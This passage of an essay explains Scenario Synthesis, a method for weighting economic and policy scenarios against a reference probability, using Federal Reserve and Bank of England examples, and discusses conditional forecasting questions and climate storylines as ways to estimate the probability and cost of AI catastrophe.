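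Finally, the 2025 paper adds a catch-all distribution for outcomes that the stories cover badly. Its median is the median of the stories' medians, its 15th percentile is the lowest of their 15th percentiles, and its 85th percentile is the highest of their 85th percentiles. A large weight on the catch-all suggests that a story is missing, but someone still has to write that story because the catch-all doesn't explain the outcomes it covers.

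### A simplified case

The method is easier to follow with only two outcomes, a slump or no slump. Suppose that the chance of a slump is 15% in the reference, 2% in the baseline and 60% in a story about a banking crisis. If w is the weight on the story, the mixture matches the reference when

0.60w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.15,

which gives w = 0.13/0.58, or about 22%. If the chance of a slump were no higher than 10% in any story, no weights could bring the mixture up to 15%. Either a story would be missing or the reference would be too pessimistic.

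An official can use the result to work out what a remedy is worth. Suppose that stricter rules for banks would halve the chance of a slump in the crisis story, from 60% to 30%. With the same weights, the overall chance would fall from 15% to about 8%, so the rules would remove about 45% of the risk, which is the quantity e in the cost-loss rule. The official could not have calculated e from the 15% or the story alone.

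The calculation treats the weight as the probability that the story's assumptions come true. Adrian and colleagues accept this reading only if the stories don't overlap, cover every possibility, and come from the same model as the reference. Otherwise, the weight measures only how much a story helps to match the reference, compared with the other stories.

The score also falls very little when the stories leave out a rare disaster, even if that is the outcome that matters most. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in the reference and zero in every story, the score is still 0.497, almost the maximum. For a tail risk, it is therefore safer to match the probability of the disaster separately, as in the example of the slump.

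### The Federal Reserve's stories in 2007 and 2018

In 2007 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could see trouble in the financial system before it reached the economic data, because it dealt with large financial firms every day and supervised the biggest banking groups. On 7 August its president, Timothy Geithner, warned the interest-rate committee that the turmoil could do serious damage by lowering asset prices, restricting credit, bringing down larger firms and weakening confidence. Much of the risk had passed to heavily indebted funds that could not easily absorb losses. Geithner added that if the committee waited for clearer evidence, it would act too late.

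This was a causal narrative without a probability. The committee left interest rates unchanged that day but began cutting them in September. In December, staff in New York put the chance that the economy would shrink in 2008 at roughly 15%. The private forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters saw much less danger.

Adrian and colleagues used both estimates as baselines for the scenarios that staff in Washington had written the same month. They first converted the estimates to cover growth from the end of 2007 to the end of 2008, which raised New York's estimated chance of a fall to 25%, compared with the private forecasters' 7%. They then shifted each baseline, rather than tilting it, so that its centre matched each scenario's forecast.

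| Story, December 2007 | Forecast growth | Weight, New York reference | Weight, private forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 24% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 24% | 31% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 24% | 31% |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Interest rates follow market prices | 1.6% | 3% | 3% |

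The credit crunch received a weight of 24% or 1%, depending on whose estimate served as the reference. The housing story received almost no weight in either case because its forecast was so close to the baseline that it added little to the mixture. Its low weight was therefore not evidence that housing was safe.

Several weights in the table are equal because of a rule that no story could outweigh the baseline. The story with more room to grow matched the private forecasters better on its own than the whole mixture did.

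The mixture matched New York's distribution poorly, mainly because even the credit crunch story was too mild. The economy actually shrank by more than 2% over the four quarters of 2008. All the stories came from a model that left out the panic selling and bank runs that make a financial crisis worse. The 2025 paper also found a gap using a different reference for 2007, with the catch-all tied for the largest weight at 27%.

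In December 2018, a calmer time, the stories covered the risks much better. With a statistical model from New York as the reference, the baseline received 48% of the weight, a story about stronger supply 15%, two stories about mild slowdowns 13% and 17%, and the financial recession 7%. With the Washington staff's statistical model, the baseline received 87% and the recession only 0.3%. Even then, the recession story's weight differed more than twentyfold between two models from the same central banking system.

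The weights also depend on which outcomes the researchers try to match. When they used the New York model to match inflation as well as growth, the weight on a slowdown abroad rose from 17% to 38%.

*Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the Bank of England's three April scenarios, using a survey of British firms' inflation expectations as the reference. Scenario B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, Scenario C a third and Scenario A almost none. With all three scenarios, the mixture covered 99% of the risks in each part of the distribution examined, compared with 87% to 89% without Scenario C. But those parts left out the top and bottom tenths, where a tail risk would be.

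All these applications were retrospective, and none tested whether officials made better decisions with the weights than without them. But they show that the method can reveal when a set of stories is too mild, if the reference is sound.

### What could serve as the reference for AI catastrophe?

For smaller harms from AI, a reference could eventually come from data. Insurers could record losses from cyberattacks and use the pattern to estimate the chance of a loss several times larger than any so far, as hydrologists do for floods. The estimate would be unreliable if AI made new kinds of attack possible, but each year's losses would help correct it.

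Financial markets are less promising for estimating the probability of extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it would happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that interest rates contain indirect evidence. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so widespread fear of extinction should push rates up. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so a rise in rates would not show which outcome people expected.

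That leaves experts' forecasts. Scenario Synthesis needs a distribution over many levels of harm, but most surveys ask about only one or two, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Researchers could ask the same experts for the chance of at least a hundred, a million and a billion deaths. This would give a fuller distribution, but nobody could check its upper end against experience.

### Conditional questions

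Forecasters can also connect a story to a probability by asking about its parts. They estimate the chance of a catastrophe if some earlier event happens, and the chance if it does not. For an earlier event E and a catastrophe C, the answers must satisfy

P(C) = P(E) × P(C if E) + P(not E) × P(C if not E).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% overall, and at 15% if AI agents cause a long national blackout by 2030, and thinks such a blackout is 20% likely. The chance without a blackout must then be 2.5%. If the forecaster also gives 5% for the case without a blackout, the estimates contradict each other and at least one has to change. With consistent estimates, the forecaster also knows in advance how far to revise the overall figure when 2030 comes.

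The equation can show that a story is exaggerated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and epidemics, the median forecast of the risk was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a team of virologists. A forecaster who gave both answers could not consistently think AI had more than a 20% chance of reaching that level in time to affect the risk, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

The Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) applies the idea to branching sets of events. Researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters in interviews what would change their minds on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. A small group of superforecasters then estimated how each possible answer would alter the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. By this measure, the average question was about nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites.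 The events are early signs of danger, like the canaries described earlier, but each comes with an estimate of how much it would change the probability of extinction.

This measure of information depends on the forecasters' own expectations, so it can't show that they would be right to change their minds. Good questions may not resolve disagreements either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Institute had sceptics and people worried about AI discuss the subject for weeks. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried. Even the most useful question they found would have closed only a small part of the gap.

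A conditional probability is also different from a causal claim. The experts in the Institute's 2026 survey thought a catastrophe much less likely if AI progresses slowly. But a law that slowed progress might reduce the risk by less than their answers suggest, because it could move development to countries with weaker safeguards. To estimate the law's effect, forecasters would have to consider the law itself and give a causal account of how companies and other governments would respond.

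### Storylines without probabilities

Some climate scientists deliberately leave out probabilities. *Storylines* (Shepherd et al., 2018) defines a storyline as a physically consistent account of past events or of a plausible future, with no probability attached in advance. Shepherd and colleagues argue that scientists understand some parts of climate change much better than others. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, but climate models often disagree about how regional winds will change. A single probability for a future flood would combine the well-understood change in moisture with the much less certain change in winds.

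A storyline takes the uncertain part as given. For example, a city that flooded last year could ask what the same storm would do in a world two degrees warmer. The storm might bring roughly 14% more rain, and engineers could calculate whether the drains would overflow. If so, the city has found a weakness without knowing how often such storms will come. Where winds could change in several ways, scientists can write a storyline for each change.

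Critics object that how often such storms occur may matter more than how much rain each one brings. If the storms became 14% wetter but half as common, flood damage might fall overall, and a city that relied on the storyline could spend too much on drains. Stott and colleagues (2016) also warn that researchers who take the winds as given will almost always find that warming made an event worse, so they may exaggerate the effect of climate change.

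Storylines could suit dangers from AI that are cheap to guard against, such as the theft of a hospital administrator's password by an AI agent. A government considering something as expensive as a halt to AI development also needs a probability. The storyline would still provide one part of the calculation, the harm that would follow if its first event happened.

### When the reference is itself a guess

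Scenario Synthesis can be no more reliable than its reference estimate. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% in a baseline where people keep control of AI, and 25% in a story where they lose it. The weight on the story then depends on whose estimate serves as the reference. The groups below answered slightly different questions, but their answers differ much more than the wording does.

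| Reference | Chance of catastrophe | Weight on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 20% |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 65% |
| Worried group | 20% | 80% |

When policymakers disagree about the reference, Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights for each candidate. In this example the range would be 0.1% to 80%, which describes the disagreement accurately but does not resolve it.

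For AI catastrophe, the method also loses its value as a check. In economics, a low weight on a frightening story may mean that the story is far-fetched or that the reference understates extreme risks. Adrian and colleagues advise anyone who doubts the reference to supply a better one, and economists can compare the past records of the alternatives. AI catastrophe has no such record, so people who want more weight on their story can choose a more pessimistic group of experts as the reference.

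The reference may not be independent of the stories. An expert who says 20% may have reached that figure by imagining the story being tested. A close match would then show only that the expert was consistent. The 2007 exercise had a milder form of this problem, because staff in New York used to build their distributions by weighting their own scenarios.

A single probability also can't determine the weights on several stories. Suppose the reference is 5% and a second story, about an epidemic, also has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. The two stories must then share a weight of about 20%, but any split between them fits equally well. An official would not know whether to spend money on controlling AI systems or on screening DNA orders unless forecasters estimated the risk from each cause separately.

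However, a guessed reference distorts some results much less than others. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe in the story where people lose control, from 25% to 12.5%. It would remove about 49% of the total risk if the researchers' median were right and about 50% if the worried group were right, although one estimate is four times the other. If the sceptics were right, it would remove only about 8%, because most of the small risk they estimate is already in the baseline. With a cost of 2 and a loss of 100, the safeguard would be worth buying on every estimate in the table except the sceptics'.
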